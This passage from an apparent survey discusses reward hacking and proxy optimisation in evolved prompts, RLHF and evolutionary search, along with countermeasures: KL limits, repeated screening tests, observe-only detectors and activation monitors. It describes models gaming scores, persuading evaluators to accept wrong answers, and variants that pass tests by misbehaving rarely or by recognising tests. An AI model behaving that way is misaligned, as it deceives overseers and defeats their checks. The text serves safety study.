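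A second measure can also expose a hack in an evolved prompt. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a prompt change that raised one score from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying wording that counted toward the score. The system became no more precise at identifying defects. But if developers keep selecting versions by the second measure, it becomes a proxy too.

Human judges can notice problems that nobody thought to include in a score. Evolutionary algorithms can use human judgment directly by having people choose the parents of each generation. Lehman notes that people find this tiring, so researchers have divided the work among many people or trained models to imitate their choices. These models need less human effort but, like a score, are an imperfect proxy.

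Human evaluators can also be fooled. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that training on human feedback can make a model more persuasive, so evaluators accept its wrong answers more often. Human judgement works best where people can check the result, as Krcah could by watching his creatures jump.

### Limiting optimisation

If a proxy becomes unreliable under heavy optimisation, developers can optimise it less. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reviews several proposals for doing this. In its own theoretical model, as Aouad and colleagues describe it, catastrophe is highly probable when an agent optimises such a proxy over a large range of outcomes.

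Developers often use a penalty on KL divergence to limit how far training moves a model from the original. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and didn't produce a higher gold score at a given distance from the original model, though they caution that this could depend on their training settings. It is hard to decide when to stop because the proxy score keeps rising after the gold score has peaked. Aouad and colleagues suggest limiting the divergence in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of preference data. If the limit equals $\ln M$, where $M$ is the amount of data, doubling the data raises the limit by only about 0.7 nats.

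A limit can also target the answers that the reward model is worst at judging. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that over-optimisation is directly related to the share of answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. On pairs of familiar answers, the reward model still agreed with the gold model 72 to 76% of the time. This supports discouraging unfamiliar answers specifically, although some of them may be unusually good.

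### The arithmetic of screening

Many controls amount to testing each variant and discarding those that misbehave. A variant can pass these tests by misbehaving only some of the time, as some of Ofria's organisms did.

Suppose a banned trait is useful, and a variant shows it with probability $p$, both in tests and in use. The variant passes one test with probability $1-p$ and then benefits from the trait a fraction $p$ of the time. If the trait is worth 1 when it appears every time, the variant's expected gain after one test is $p(1-p)$. After $n$ tests it is

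$$p(1-p)^n,$$

which is highest when $p = 1/(n+1)$.

| Number of tests | Most profitable $p$ | Chance of passing every test | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 39% | 0.04 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 37% | 0.004 |

More tests make the most profitable variant misbehave less often, but they never eliminate its misbehaviour. That may be good enough if each instance of misbehaviour does limited harm, but even 99 tests leave a serious problem if a single instance could be catastrophic.

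The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, that each one detects the trait whenever it appears, and that a single failure removes the variant. It also assumes that a variant behaves the same way in tests and in use. A variant that can recognise a test can behave perfectly there and misbehave everywhere else, and more tests of the same kind will not remove it.

The least realistic assumption is probably that a variant has nothing to lose except the gain from the trait. A variant that fails a test also loses the success it would have had by behaving well. If that success is worth 1 and the trait adds up to $g$, the expected total is

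$$(1+gp)(1-p)^n.$$

Misbehaving now benefits a variant only if $g$ is greater than $n$. With one test, the trait has to more than double a variant's success, and with nine it has to increase it more than tenfold. Under these assumptions, enough tests can remove the incentive. But $g$ may be large if a variant faces tests once and is then used for years. Ofria eventually tracked copying rates along each lineage, in effect testing organisms while they were in use. Keeping replication under human control would also stop a misbehaving variant that passed the tests from spreading by itself.

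### Using detectors only to observe

Deng and colleagues warn that training against a detector can favour whatever the detector misses. Developers can instead keep the detector out of the reward and use it only to observe. A fall in detected hacking is then better evidence that the model has improved, because training hasn't rewarded it for avoiding detection. If the detector does find hacking, developers can still stop the run, repair the environment or return to an earlier copy of the model.

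Detectors that monitor a model's internal activity may give some warning of reward hacking. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports that signs of it often appear in that activity before they appear in the model's final output. The experiments used one benchmark and a few model families, so it isn't clear how widely this holds.

If developers use a detector only to observe hacks, the hacks keep earning reward until someone intervenes. Some selection also remains. A developer who trains twenty models and releases the one with the fewest detected hacks is still selecting on the detector's results. But choosing once among twenty models applies far less pressure than adjusting the weights against the detector at every training step, so the detector should stay informative for longer.

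### Searching for varied failures

The controls described so far work best on failures that people have already thought of. Lehman proposes using evolution to look for others. Quality diversity algorithms search for many different good solutions instead of a single best one. To test a delivery robot, for example, a tester could make a grid of weather conditions and obstacle types. The algorithm would alter test scenarios and, for each cell, keep the one that caused the worst failure. An ordinary search might return a hundred versions of the same crash in heavy rain, whereas this one would also keep failures in clear weather.

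Lehman cites a 2015 experiment in which a single run of an evolutionary algorithm produced a varied set of images that a neural network confidently misidentified. In a 2010 study, researchers used a related method to test the software for a robot's navigation and a car's door locks. Lehman also suggests using POET's evolved obstacle courses as a test suite.

These examples show that the method can find real failures, but not how many it misses. People still have to choose the grid and define what counts as a failure. They can get this wrong, as with the AlphaEvolve jailbreaks that scored well by crashing the server. A search for varied failures might at least have kept some other attacks alongside the crashes.

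### Control and creativity in open-ended search

Control is harder when a search is meant to produce things nobody has thought of. Ecoffet and colleagues call this a tension between control and creativity. They compare two societies trying to invent the same technology. One lets scientists study anything and share everything, so it may make more discoveries, including dangerous ones. The other controls research so tightly that it may never invent the technology.

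They also argue that some loss of control can be good. Humans who pursued only reproduction would have little use for art or justice, so much of what people value depends on departing from what evolution selected for. This is a fair point about humans, but it gives a developer no reason to expect an AI's departures to be equally welcome.

The biological evidence is mixed. Breeders made foxes tame in about 30 generations, which suggests that people can sometimes shape what an open-ended process has already produced. But the cane toads that people released in Australia to control a pest failed to control it and caused great ecological damage. Ecoffet and colleagues make few confident recommendations and mostly propose experiments. For instance, researchers could run a search for a while, make several copies of it, and continue each with different random numbers to see how far the results diverge.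 They also propose a benchmark in which a search has to find certain kinds of solution without ever producing certain others.

Later work has answered only parts of these questions. Lin and colleagues sorted attacks on self-evolving agents into 25 areas and judged that 17 had no effective defence, although their analysis mainly concerns security against attackers. Deng and colleagues ran each of their eight test plans ten times with different random numbers. Hacking began at different times, but they could predict the typical timing with their simulator. This supports Ecoffet and colleagues' hope that complicated searches have some predictable large-scale patterns. But the SimHack experiments used a fixed set of problems and two known loopholes, while an open-ended search can keep creating new problems, each with its own loopholes.
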